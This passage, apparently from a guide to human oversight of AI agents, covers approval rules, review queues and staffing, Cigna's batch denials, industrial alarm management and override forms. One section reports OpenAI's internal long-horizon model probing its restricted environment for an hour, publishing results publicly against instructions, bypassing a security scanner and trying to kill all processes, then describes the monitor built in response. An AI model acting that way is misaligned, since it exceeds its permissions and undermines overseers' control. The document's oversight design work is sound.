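| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the gap between standing rules and approval every time was about 20 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and the automated reviewer was smaller, and it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

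The rules failed because participants set most of them to "ask", which left the decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, while people who reviewed every action individually approved only 40%. No task required access to private information, so "never" would have blocked every excessive action of that kind without blocking anything useful, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". The participants who set rules felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

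In the middle group, the model had picked out all seven excessive actions, along with three that the tasks required, but people still approved 46% of the excessive ones. If the software had blocked all ten, it would have stopped every excessive action, but also the three required ones. This is a reason to prefer Claude Code's approach, in which the automated reviewer blocks an action and the agent looks for another way before a person has to decide.

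Both groups with fewer requests approved a larger share of the excessive actions they were asked about, so fewer requests did not make people more careful. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause fatigue, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit over a long working day. But it suggests that cutting the number of requests will not restore attention by itself.

The study has some weaknesses. Yan is its only author, and recruited 19 of the standing-rules group's 35 members specifically for that group, after randomly assigning the other participants. This probably did not create the result, because the gap was 25 points among the participants assigned at random. However, nothing real was at stake, and some of the "excessive" actions may have been welcome. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

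Yan suggests that an interface should show people how many requests an "ask" rule is likely to produce before they choose it. The interface could also propose a narrower rule after several similar approvals, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may come from fatigue. Yan would have the user confirm the new rule, but this only partly addresses the problem, because a tired user may approve that too. For actions that are easy to reverse, a short countdown during which the user can cancel may work better than an approval request.

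### Rules that software enforces

A standing rule limits an agent only if it decides the case in advance and something outside the agent enforces it. Michael and Roesner argue for deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary code applies the rule and gives the same answer every time. A reviewer built on a language model can give different answers to the same case, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works. Code that blocks payments to new cards has neither weakness, provided it is correct.

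Writing the rules is difficult because code can check an amount or a destination but cannot work out what someone meant by "clean up old branches". Twelve of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed enforce rules deterministically, in some cases by asking the user. None of the 21 combines deterministic enforcement with low user effort and rules written in an unambiguous formal language.

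Michael and Roesner also examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between constant requests and an automated reviewer they could hardly inspect or adjust. When the researchers selected "Needs approval" for an email tool in Claude's chat app, the app created a draft without asking them. A draft is harmless, but the setting was misleading about who was deciding. Codex did better because its automated review was a visible setting that was off by default.

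Businesses that use auto mode often combine it with fixed rules and personal review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's customers. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous deletion commands outright. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people. At the software company Gusto, an engineer checks each action by hand when he works on production systems. These accounts show where enthusiastic users still want fixed rules or human review, but they are not evidence that auto mode is safe, because Anthropic chose the customers and published the accounts.

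### Fewer refunds in the queue

The shop can divide its work similarly, with a standing rule for the safest refunds and a limit at the price paid. Suppose that 200 of the 300 refunds waiting each day are for items the warehouse has already received, match the price paid, and go back to the original card. In random checks, only 0.5% of these refunds are wrong. Even if each error cost the shop $250, review would be justified under the cost rule only if more than about 1.3% were wrong. The shop can therefore pay all 200 under a standing rule, with a cap on the daily total in case the estimate is wrong.

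If 15 of the original 300 refunds were wrong, the remaining 100 contain 14 of them, so about one case in seven is now wrong instead of one in 20. The same 15 hours of work allow nine minutes per case instead of three, which is long enough to phone a customer or examine a suspicious photograph. Yan's results suggest that reviewers may not use the extra time well, so the shop should plant some known bad refunds in the shorter queue and count how many the reviewers refuse.

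## Running a review queue

A reviewer who should have nine minutes for a difficult refund may rush it when a colleague is ill or cases arrive faster than usual, because he sees the queue growing. Rules on assignment, order, deadlines and staffing can prevent much of this.

An action enters the queue when the shop's rules require it to wait for a person. The software should merge requests about the same order, so that a customer who writes three times produces one case. One person then sees all the related requests, such as a $50 credit and a $180 refund for the same cracked tank.

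### Who gets which case

Reviewers who choose their own cases tend to put off the hard ones. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to check an AI's marks on student tests. Two of the four groups considered focusing on the tests that were easiest to check. In the shop, the same approach would leave the suspicious photographs until the end of the day, so the software should normally give the next case to the next free reviewer.

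One shared queue is faster than a separate queue for each reviewer, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has cases waiting. Some cases still need a particular person. If only one reviewer can recognise faked photographs, the cases that need her form their own queue, which stops when she is away. The software should also keep a complaint about a refused refund away from the reviewer who refused it.

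The cost rule justifies a second review for an action that could cost $50,000 but not for an ordinary $150 refund. When a case needs two reviewers, the software should hide the first decision until the second reviewer has entered theirs, and a supervisor should settle any disagreement.

### Which case comes first

Taking the oldest case first is fair and easy to explain, and no case gets forgotten. If all cases take about the same time, any other order would only shift waiting from some customers to others without shortening the average wait.

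Reviewers can often order a queue better by the harm a delay would do than by the amount at stake. A shop loses nothing while a $5,000 refund is on hold. Delay does more harm when a payment has already gone out but can still be cancelled, or when a warning about a dangerous product is waiting for review.

To keep the total cost of delay low, a reviewer can divide each case's cost per minute of delay by the minutes the case will take, and start with the case that has the highest result. Suppose delay costs $1 a minute for case A, which takes six minutes, and $0.50 a minute for case B, which takes two. If the reviewer starts with A, B waits six minutes at a cost of $3. If the reviewer starts with B, A waits two minutes at a cost of $2. The reviewer should start with B, even though delay costs more per minute for A.

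Reviewing cases in order of deadline works better when they have a sharp cut-off, such as the moment a bank settles a payment. It works well as long as reviewers can meet every deadline. When they can't, they keep turning to whichever case is about to expire and may finish one after another slightly too late. Someone then has to decide which cases to drop or hand to someone else.

For the shop, it is enough to put payments that staff can still cancel first, in order of settlement time, and sort everything else by age. Every ordinary refund has the same four-hour deadline, so the oldest is also the closest to its deadline. If urgent cases keep arriving, an ordinary refund could wait all day, so the software should move it to the front once it reaches a set age.

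### When nobody answers

AWS counts an approval process without a time limit among the common mistakes, because the agent can stall indefinitely when reviewers are away. It advises passing the case to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. Which default is safe depends on the action:

| When time runs out, the software | Safe if | Unsafe if |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the action | Doing nothing costs little, and the customer or agent can ask again | Doing nothing causes harm |
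| Carries out the action | The action is small and easy to reverse, or delay is worse than a mistake | The action is costly or permanent, or somebody could profit from a backlog |
| Passes the case on | Another person is on duty who can judge it and has time | The next person has the same backlog |

Carrying out the action is the riskiest choice because a backlog then leads to automatic approvals. A fraudster who knew that the shop paid unreviewed claims after four hours could send in hundreds and wait. There is also seldom much reason to do this, since an action safe enough to go ahead unreviewed could have gone ahead at once under a standing rule. The main exception is an emergency. For example, a product recall notice might go out if no one responds within an hour, using wording a manager approved in advance.

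Refusing when time runs out protects the shop's money but leaves an honest customer with a broken machine. The record should show that the refusal came from a timeout, because counting it as a reviewer's decision would distort both the catch rate and the false-block rate. The shop should also tell the customer that nobody has decided yet. Michigan's MiDAS treated a claimant's failure to respond as grounds for a fraud finding, and it would be even harder to defend a shop that penalized customers because its own staff hadn't responded.

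Escalating a case only postpones the decision, so the escalation chain needs a final step. In the shop, an unreviewed refund goes to a second reviewer after four hours and to the shift supervisor two hours later, and the money stays on hold throughout. A payment the bank will settle within an hour needs a shorter limit, perhaps ten minutes, so the second reviewer still has time to act.

### How many reviewers

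The shop's original queue receives 30 refunds an hour at three minutes each, which makes 90 minutes of work per hour. Two reviewers can do that with half an hour to spare between them, yet cases still wait, because several may arrive together. The standard formula for such waiting lines is Erlang C, named after A. K. Erlang, a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges. It uses five quantities:

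| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Cases that arrive per hour | 30 |
| μ | Cases that one reviewer can finish per hour | 20 |
| N | Number of reviewers | 2 |
| a | Workload, λ / μ: the number of reviewers the work would keep constantly busy | 1.5 |
| u | Share of their time that reviewers are busy, a / N | 0.75 |

The first step is the chance P that a new case finds every reviewer busy. For two reviewers,

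P = X / (1 + a + X), where X = a² / (2 × (1 − u))

Here X is 2.25 / 0.5, or 4.5, so P is 4.5 / 7, or about 64%. (For N reviewers, X becomes a^N / (N! × (1 − u)), where N! is the product of the whole numbers up to N, and the sum before X runs from 1 and a up to a^(N−1) / (N−1)!.) The mean wait is this chance divided by the spare capacity:

mean wait = P / (N × μ − λ)

The two reviewers can finish 40 cases an hour and receive 30, so the mean wait is 0.64 / 10 hours, or 3.9 minutes. The same formula gives the other rows below:

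| Situation | Reviews per hour | Minutes each | Reviewers | Time busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 30 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 3.9 min |
| Separate queue for each reviewer | 15 each | 3 | 1 each | 75% | 9.0 min |
| One case in ten gets a second review | 33 | 3 | 2 | 83% | 6.4 min |
| Busy day | 38 | 3 | 2 | 95% | 28 min |
| Busy day, third reviewer | 38 | 3 | 3 | 63% | 1.1 min |
| Busy day, reviewers hurry | 38 | 2.5 | 2 | 79% | 4.2 min |
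| Only the 100 hardest cases | 10 | 9 | 2 | 75% | 11.6 min |

On the busy day, arrivals rise by about a quarter, but the mean wait becomes seven times as long because spare capacity falls from ten cases an hour to two. If 40 cases arrived each hour, there would be no spare capacity and the backlog would tend to keep growing.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently, that review times vary widely around their average, and that customers don't give up. If every review took exactly three minutes, the waits would be roughly half as long. A faulty batch of coffee machines would make the waits longer, because the claims would arrive together. The results are long-run averages. A queue near capacity builds up slowly, so the average wait on a busy day that starts with an empty list would be less than 28 minutes.

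Even a 28-minute wait is well within the four-hour deadline, so the greater danger is to the quality of the reviews. On a normal day about two cases are waiting at any moment, but when 38 arrive an hour the average is about 18. If the reviewers spend half a minute less on each case, the mean wait drops from 28 minutes to about four. Hurrying therefore achieves most of the reduction in waiting time that a third reviewer would, and any loss of quality doesn't show up on the screen.

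When reviewers hurry, the cost appears later as wrong refunds. At $2 for three minutes, a third reviewer costs $400 for a ten-hour day. If 5% of that day's 380 refunds are wrong, $2,850 is at stake, so adding the reviewer covers the $400 if hurrying would otherwise lower the catch rate by at least 14 percentage points. For a smaller drop, having a trained colleague from another team help during the busiest hours would be cheaper.

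### A limit on the load

Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 report for the Australian government, recommend setting the limit before the queue overflows. An organisation should define the largest load that a reviewer can sustain, separately for each level of risk and for a set period. If the load goes above the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They warn that reviewers can be overloaded long before a specific error gets through, and they list six measures to track. Applied to the shop, these could give the following warnings:

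| Measure | Warning sign in the shop |
|---|---|
| Age of waiting cases | The oldest is close to its four-hour deadline |
| Approvals per hour | A reviewer approves 30 cases an hour when careful work allows 20 |
| Time spent on each case | It falls whenever the list grows |
| Share of cases passed to someone else | It falls to nothing because nobody has time to ask, or jumps because reviewers want to clear their lists |
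| Share of decisions overridden | It falls although the refunds are of the same kind as before |
| Share of planted errors caught | It falls |

Each organisation has to find its own limit. The shop could start with 16 ordinary refunds an hour per reviewer, which would keep reviewers busy 80% of the time with a mean wait of about five minutes. For nine-minute cases, the equivalent is about five an hour. If reviewers miss planted errors at that pace, the limit is too high, however short the calculated wait is.

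Slowing the agents works best when they generate the work themselves. A programming agent that proposes fewer changes puts fewer in the queue. The refund agent only answers customers, who will keep writing, so slowing it makes them wait for a reply instead of a reviewer's decision. This would still keep the reviewers' list manageable, and a manager would see the backlog as a shortage of staff. Raising the $200 threshold for the afternoon would clear the list faster, but larger refunds would go out without review on a day when the shop knows little about why so many requests are arriving.

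### Cigna's batches

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, could sign off a batch of cases at once. Its PxDx system compares the treatment on a claim with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts that treatment. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that claims without a match went to a company doctor, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

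At about 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 47 doctors working full-time for two months.

Batch sign-off also made more small claims worth denying, because reviewing them cost Cigna almost nothing. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. The cost rule counts wrongful refusals as a cost, but here patients could bear much of that cost.

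Cigna sent the doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared these cases. It estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so it could not expect appeals to reveal many mistakes. One patient, himself a doctor, did appeal, and seven months after his $350 blood test an outside reviewer found that it was justified.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a press statement, Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors for relatively low-cost procedures. On its fact page about the system, Cigna states that it automatically pays 94% of PxDx claims, that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims, and that the system matches codes without algorithms or artificial intelligence. According to Cigna, as reported in Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, unmatched claims are sent to a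 physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time.

Both sets of numbers could be right. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the total, PxDx handled about five million claims in those two months. But the criticism concerns the claims that reached a doctor, and an average of 1.2 seconds per claim is hard to reconcile with individual review. The former doctor also said that batches of 50 took ten seconds.

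Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered the treatments. It also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the rest of the case, after Cigna presented unrebutted evidence that it had not used PxDx on their claims. But it let the case proceed on a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests.

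The plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used the system. The court held that the promise does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that, if the allegations are true, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

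No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives 30 November 2027 as the trial date and mentions a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the California court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members.

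Reviewers can sometimes reasonably decide many cases together. The shop's supervisor could cancel twelve duplicate payments with one command because they had one cause and she had checked it. But if nobody needs to open the individual files, the organisation has in effect adopted a standing rule and should treat the decisions as automated. A doctor's signature on each denial suggests to the patient that somebody considered the case, even if nobody did.

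### What reviewers need from the job

Reviewers can also tire themselves by doing more than the job requires. In the workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check the AI's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's mark. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. Participants then discussed what would have helped and designed their own screens on paper.

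The participants wanted a clear role first. One knew that she was supposed to oversee the AI, but the layout looked like an exam, so she fell back into grading. Two groups therefore left out the "accept" button for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the whole task. This design would suit the shop's daily random sample of refunds that went through without review, where the reviewer looks for patterns of error. It would not work for refunds on hold, because each of those needs a decision.

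All four groups considered progress bars, though one later removed its bar. What the bar counts probably matters more than whether there is one. Cigna's scorecards also showed progress, measured in cases cleared. Faas and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the effect of their work, such as how many of the AI's errors they found. The shop could show how much money reviewers saved and how many customers received the right amount because of a correction. It should show both, because a reviewer who sees only the savings may start refusing honest claims.

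Participants also wanted contact with colleagues, and one group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny answers. In the shop, a shared page of strange cases could also help reviewers spot a general fault in the agent, for example when two of them have each seen one ignored voucher.

The workshops were small, and nobody tested whether the paper designs would help people catch more errors. The participants were students and researchers who each attended two sessions of two hours, whereas refund reviewers do the work every day. The results are useful mainly as a list of things to try.

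Reid and colleagues also recommend leaving some decisions entirely to people. In the shop, each reviewer could settle ten refunds a day from the customer's message and the payment record, without a proposal from the agent. This would keep reviewers in practice at deciding what a customer is owed, and would cost the shop $20 per reviewer, minus what it would have paid to review those cases anyway.

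## Building an exception view

The exception view has to show the shift supervisor the few events that need her attention out of 2,000 refund requests a day, because she has no list of requests to work through. She misses a fault if the view leaves out too much, but if it shows too much she stops reading it, as Knight Capital's staff did with their 97 warning emails.

### What counts as an exception

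Four kinds of event cover most of what she needs to see:

| Kind | Rule in the shop | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Broken limit | Refunds on an order exceed the price paid | A full refund for a machine that was never damaged |
| Unusual pattern | Refunds this hour are more than double the normal number | Fraud that grows slowly enough to look normal |
| Stalled task | A request has made no progress for 30 minutes | An agent that stays busy repeating a failed step |
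| Missing data | The bank's records are more than five minutes old | Records that arrive on time but are wrong |

Broken limits are the easiest to handle, since ordinary code can check them and the supervisor can see at once what is wrong. Unusual patterns take more judgement. Refunds may double because of fraud, a faulty batch of coffee machines or returns after Christmas, so the entry should show the normal number of refunds beside the current one.

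Some kinds of work produce better warning signs than others. Reid and colleagues point out that errors in software surface quickly because a program can test code automatically. But in law a qualified person has to judge the result, and in long-range planning an early mistake affects every later step. An exception view for a legal agent can't rely on failed tests, so it might have to list every draft that a lawyer hasn't checked within a set time.

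### When the view is empty

An empty exception view can mean that nothing is wrong or that the data have stopped arriving. To tell the two apart, each source should send a short signal, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals even when there is nothing to report. If the bank's heartbeat stops at 13:40, the view should replace "No overpaid orders" with "Overpaid orders unknown since 13:40" and list the missing heartbeat as a separate entry.

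A heartbeat shows only that a program is still sending messages, and the rule that looks for overpaid orders could be broken while the messages continue. The shop can test the rule by creating a fake order every hour with a price of $1 and a refund of $2. If no entry appears within a minute, the software alerts the supervisor that the check has failed.

It also helps to compare two sources that are unlikely to fail together. In the coffee-machine case, the payment service had no record of the first $180, but the bank did. A line showing both totals for the day would reveal the difference even if neither source had reported a fault.

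### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

A false signal combined with too many alarms contributed to an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

A control valve was shut, but the control system indicated that it was open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel it could not leave. HSE's investigation found that, in the last 11 minutes, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read an alarm in that time, let alone decide how to respond.

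HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists other failures, including poor maintenance and an attempt to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The control screens also gave no overview of the process, and better-sorted alarms might not have been enough without one. A display comparing flow into the vessel with flow out could have pointed to the closed valve, whatever the valve's own signal showed.

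The shop's exception view should likewise show a few totals above the list: requests received and settled, money refunded, and the prices customers paid on those orders. A supervisor can use them to spot problems that no rule covers.

### Every alarm needs a response

The process industries have a well-developed method for deciding which alarms to keep. Its two main references are ISA-18.2, a standard that the International Society of Automation published in 2009 and updated in 2016, and *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users. Engineers know the guide as EEMUA 191.

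Under ISA-18.2, an alarm signals a fault or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response" (quoted in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*). A message that requires no response is therefore not an alarm. HSE adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

Engineers apply these principles in a review called rationalisation. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* describes a team from operations, maintenance, safety and other departments asking whether each proposed alarm indicates an abnormal condition, whether an operator has to act, and whether another alarm already indicates the same condition.

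Most of the shop's first ideas for alarms would fail this review. "The agent paid a $190 refund" describes normal work and belongs in a log. "Payment service slow" and "payments unconfirmed" usually have the same cause, so the view needs only one of them. "The bank has settled a duplicate payment" requires action, but not within minutes, because the payment can no longer be cancelled. It should go to whoever writes to customers.

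For each alarm it keeps, the team records the reason for it, the consequence of ignoring it, the expected action, the time available to act and the priority. If nobody can say what the expected action is, the team should either work it out or remove the alarm. Hospitals have a similar problem with drug alerts that doctors routinely dismiss.

### How many alarms one person can handle

*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, compiles recommended limits on alarm rates. In normal operation, an operator's console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two in that time is poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond.

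After a serious upset, an operator should receive no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes. A higher rate is an alarm flood, which ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A system should be in flood less than 1% of the time.

Many plants have been far from these targets. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with figures from four groups of industries:

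| | Alarms in a day (average) | Highest number in ten minutes | Alarms whose condition is still present (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA's recommendation | 144 | 10 | 9 |
| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 220 | 50 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 180 | 100 |
| Power | 2,000 | 350 | 65 |
| Other industries | 900 | 180 | 35 |

Average alarm rates are about 6 to 14 times the recommended figure, but peak rates are 18 to 35 times too high. The peaks matter more because an operator hardly needs alarms while the plant is stable.

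The recommended average alarm rate is achievable. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) reports that about a third of 37 consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants met it in normal operation, and about another quarter had a manageable one to two alarms per ten minutes.

These limits come from large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. The shop can start from the same reasoning. If its supervisor also needs ten minutes to investigate an entry, fix the problem and confirm that the fix worked, she can handle 60 entries in a ten-hour day.

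One badly chosen pattern could use up most of that. Suppose that ten of the day's 2,000 requests are fraudulent, and a fraud detector flags eight of them along with 2% of the honest ones. The supervisor gets 48 entries, of which 40 are false. A stricter setting that flags five of the frauds and 0.5% of the honest requests produces 15 entries, of which 10 are false. It misses three more frauds but leaves her room to review 33 other entries.

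A single fault can also produce many exceptions at once. The twelve overpaid orders all appeared within ten minutes, and listing them separately would exceed the limit of ten entries. They should form one entry, "12 orders overpaid", which the supervisor can open to check each order. She needs these details because the software may group events that only look alike, and a thirteenth order added to the group might be a real fraud.

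### Keeping the list short

Alarm systems deteriorate as people add alarms and equipment ages, so the review has to continue. A full review of every alarm takes a lot of work. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that existing plants with otherwise acceptable systems start with the "bad actors", the few alarms that go off often and unnecessarily.

A common bad actor is the chattering alarm, which switches on and off repeatedly because a value hovers around its limit. The usual remedies are a short delay and a gap between the levels that start and clear the alarm. In the shop, an entry for unconfirmed payments could appear when there are more than ten and clear only when there are fewer than five.

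An operator may also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, or hide it temporarily. The software should bring it back after a set time, because whoever hid it during a busy hour may forget it or finish their shift. Entries that stay open for a day or more need a different response, because they may indicate an unrepaired fault or a rule that no longer fits the work. The IChemE Safety Centre gives a target of fewer than five of these stale alarms under ISA-18.2 and fewer than ten under EEMUA 191.

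Before adding or changing a rule, the shop can run it on last month's records to see how many entries it would have produced. A rule that would have produced 900 entries needs more work before its results appear in the exception view.

### What each entry should show

An entry should let the supervisor act without searching other screens. For the duplicate refunds, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
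|---|---|
| What happened | 12 orders have refunds above the price paid |
| Since when | First at 14:02, latest at 14:11 |
| What is at stake | $1,740 overpaid so far, rising by about $174 a minute |
| What you can do | Stop all refunds, cancel the 12 payments, or open the orders |
| By when | Stop refunds now. The bank settles the first duplicate at 15:05 |
| Source | Bank's record, last updated at 14:12 |

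The start time helps the supervisor diagnose the fault, because she can check what else changed at about 14:02. She can use the rate of loss to decide whether she can afford to investigate first. At $174 a minute, ten minutes of investigation would cost as much as the fault already has, so she should stop the refunds and then look for the cause. If the loss were $2 a minute, she could leave the agent running for honest customers.

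The entry needs two deadlines because the two actions have different time limits. If it were marked only "urgent", she would not know that she has minutes to prevent further payments but almost an hour to cancel the existing ones.

Priority should depend on the consequence and the time available. The recommended split in the process industries is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high, which would give the shop at most three high-priority entries among 60. If far more than 5% are high, either the operation is dangerous or the priorities are wrong. Managers tend to rate their own department's alarms as important, so the team that reviews the alarms should assign the priorities.

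### One person and several agents

Many developers now run several programming agents at once, and each agent needs attention at different times. Robotics researchers faced the same problem with people controlling several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", which is how long it can work without attention. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can control.

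Suppose each agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs the developer for three. It takes up three minutes of every 15, or a fifth of her time, so she can handle at most five:

fan-out = time alone / time needed from the person + 1 = 12 / 3 + 1 = 5

If an agent works for 12 minutes after an operator deals with it, she has time for four others at three minutes each, so she can handle five in total.

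This works perfectly only if the agents take turns. In practice, two may need her at once, and one has to wait. She also needs time to remember what each agent was doing. If that adds a minute to every visit, the formula gives 12 / 4 + 1, or four agents.

The table shows the effect of both, assuming that the times vary randomly around their averages and that an agent stops while it waits:

| Agents | Mean wait, 3-minute visits | Agents working on average | Mean wait, 4-minute visits | Agents working on average |
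|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 min | 2.2 | 2.4 min | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 min | 2.8 | 4.2 min | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.7 min | 3.2 | 6.5 min | 2.7 |
| 6 | 5.4 min | 3.5 | 9.3 min | 2.8 |

If the five agents took turns perfectly, four would be working at any moment, but with random timing and four-minute visits, fewer than three are working. Adding a sixth agent then contributes less than a fifth of one agent's work and makes every agent wait longer.

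*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports a simulation in which one person controlled several unmanned aircraft. Including waiting times lowered the predicted number of aircraft one person could control by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Even when the aircraft needed the operator only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%. The same reduction would mean a developer could supervise about three programming agents instead of five, though an aircraft simulation is only a rough guide to programming work.

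An exception view can help a developer catch up with her agents faster. For each agent, it could show the task, what has changed since she last looked, and the decision the agent needs from her. Mitchell and colleagues ask agent developers for interfaces that help people regain awareness of what a system is doing, because people who only watch it gradually lose that awareness. They trace this concern to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over.

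The formula can also overstate how many agents a developer can supervise well. If she glances at each agent for one minute, fan-out rises to 13, but her supervision hasn't improved. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers saved time by assuming that a coding agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts reduce the time per visit, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error.

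The time an agent runs before asking for help can also be misleading on its own. An agent may run for 12 minutes but make its first serious mistake after four. If the developer has to check every four minutes to catch mistakes in time, fan-out is 4 / 3 + 1, or about two agents.

A person's attention is hard to time directly, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measure the fan-out first and calculate the effort from it. A manager could do something similar. If a developer can keep up with only three agents that each work alone for 12 minutes, each agent takes about six minutes of her time per cycle, twice the first estimate.

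### Watching a whole sequence of actions

An agent that works for hours or days can cause harm through steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company encountered this problem with an internal model built for very long tasks.

While OpenAI limited the model to monitored internal use, it noticed unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it also published them on GitHub, a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but several participants in the same programming contest had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it.

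The model had spent about an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment before it published anything. A good exception rule would flag repeated attempts to do something the system has already blocked. In this case, it would have given a person time to intervene before the results became public. In another case, the model wrote to the user that it was getting around a security scanner. A warning like that is easy to miss in a long log, so an exception view should show it at the top.

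OpenAI paused access to the model, then built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

Pausing a long task before alerting the user is a sensible design because the user may be asleep or in a meeting when the alert arrives. The pause delays the task but prevents further harm until the user responds. The drawback is that false alarms stop useful work. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

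To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, which did no harm only because it timed out. An alarm system should rate an event by the harm it could have done, so this miss looks more serious than OpenAI rated it.

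OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before the post and reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards since. It doesn't give a catch rate, a false-alarm rate or how long unwanted actions went on before anyone noticed them. Without those figures, it is hard to know whether the safeguards worked or the monitor missed a serious incident. OpenAI could learn more by having people read a random sample of the sessions the monitor let through.

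## Designing override forms and learning from them

When the reviewer cut the coffee-machine refund from $240 to $180, he corrected one payment. The agent will repeat the mistake with the next voucher unless somebody learns why he changed the amount, and the override form may be the only place he gives the reason.

### What the form should hold

| Item | Entry for the coffee machine | Who enters it |
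|---|---|---|
| System's decision | Pay $240.00 to the original card | Software |
| Replacement | Pay $180.00 to the same card | Reviewer |
| Reason | "Refund above price paid", with the note "She used a $60 voucher" | Reviewer |
| Evidence relied on | Payment record for the order | Reviewer, by ticking a record on the screen |
| Authority used | Reviewers may lower a refund without asking anyone | Software |
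| How long it lasts | This refund only | Software |
| Who hears about it | The customer now, and the team that maintains the agent at the end of the month | Software |

The software should save the system's decision exactly as the reviewer saw it, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a fault had shown staff wrong risk scores. The researchers could not reproduce the fault, so they relied on the scores that staff had seen. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, recommends keeping an algorithm's outputs together with advisers' descriptions of how they used them.

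Each reason on the list should point to a different fix. "Refund above price paid" suggests that the agent lacks voucher data, while "photograph looks false" suggests that such cases need a specialist. "Reviewed" would fit every case, so the shop would learn nothing from it. Six or seven reasons are probably enough, plus "other", which should require a note. If many notes under "other" describe the same problem, that problem should get its own entry.

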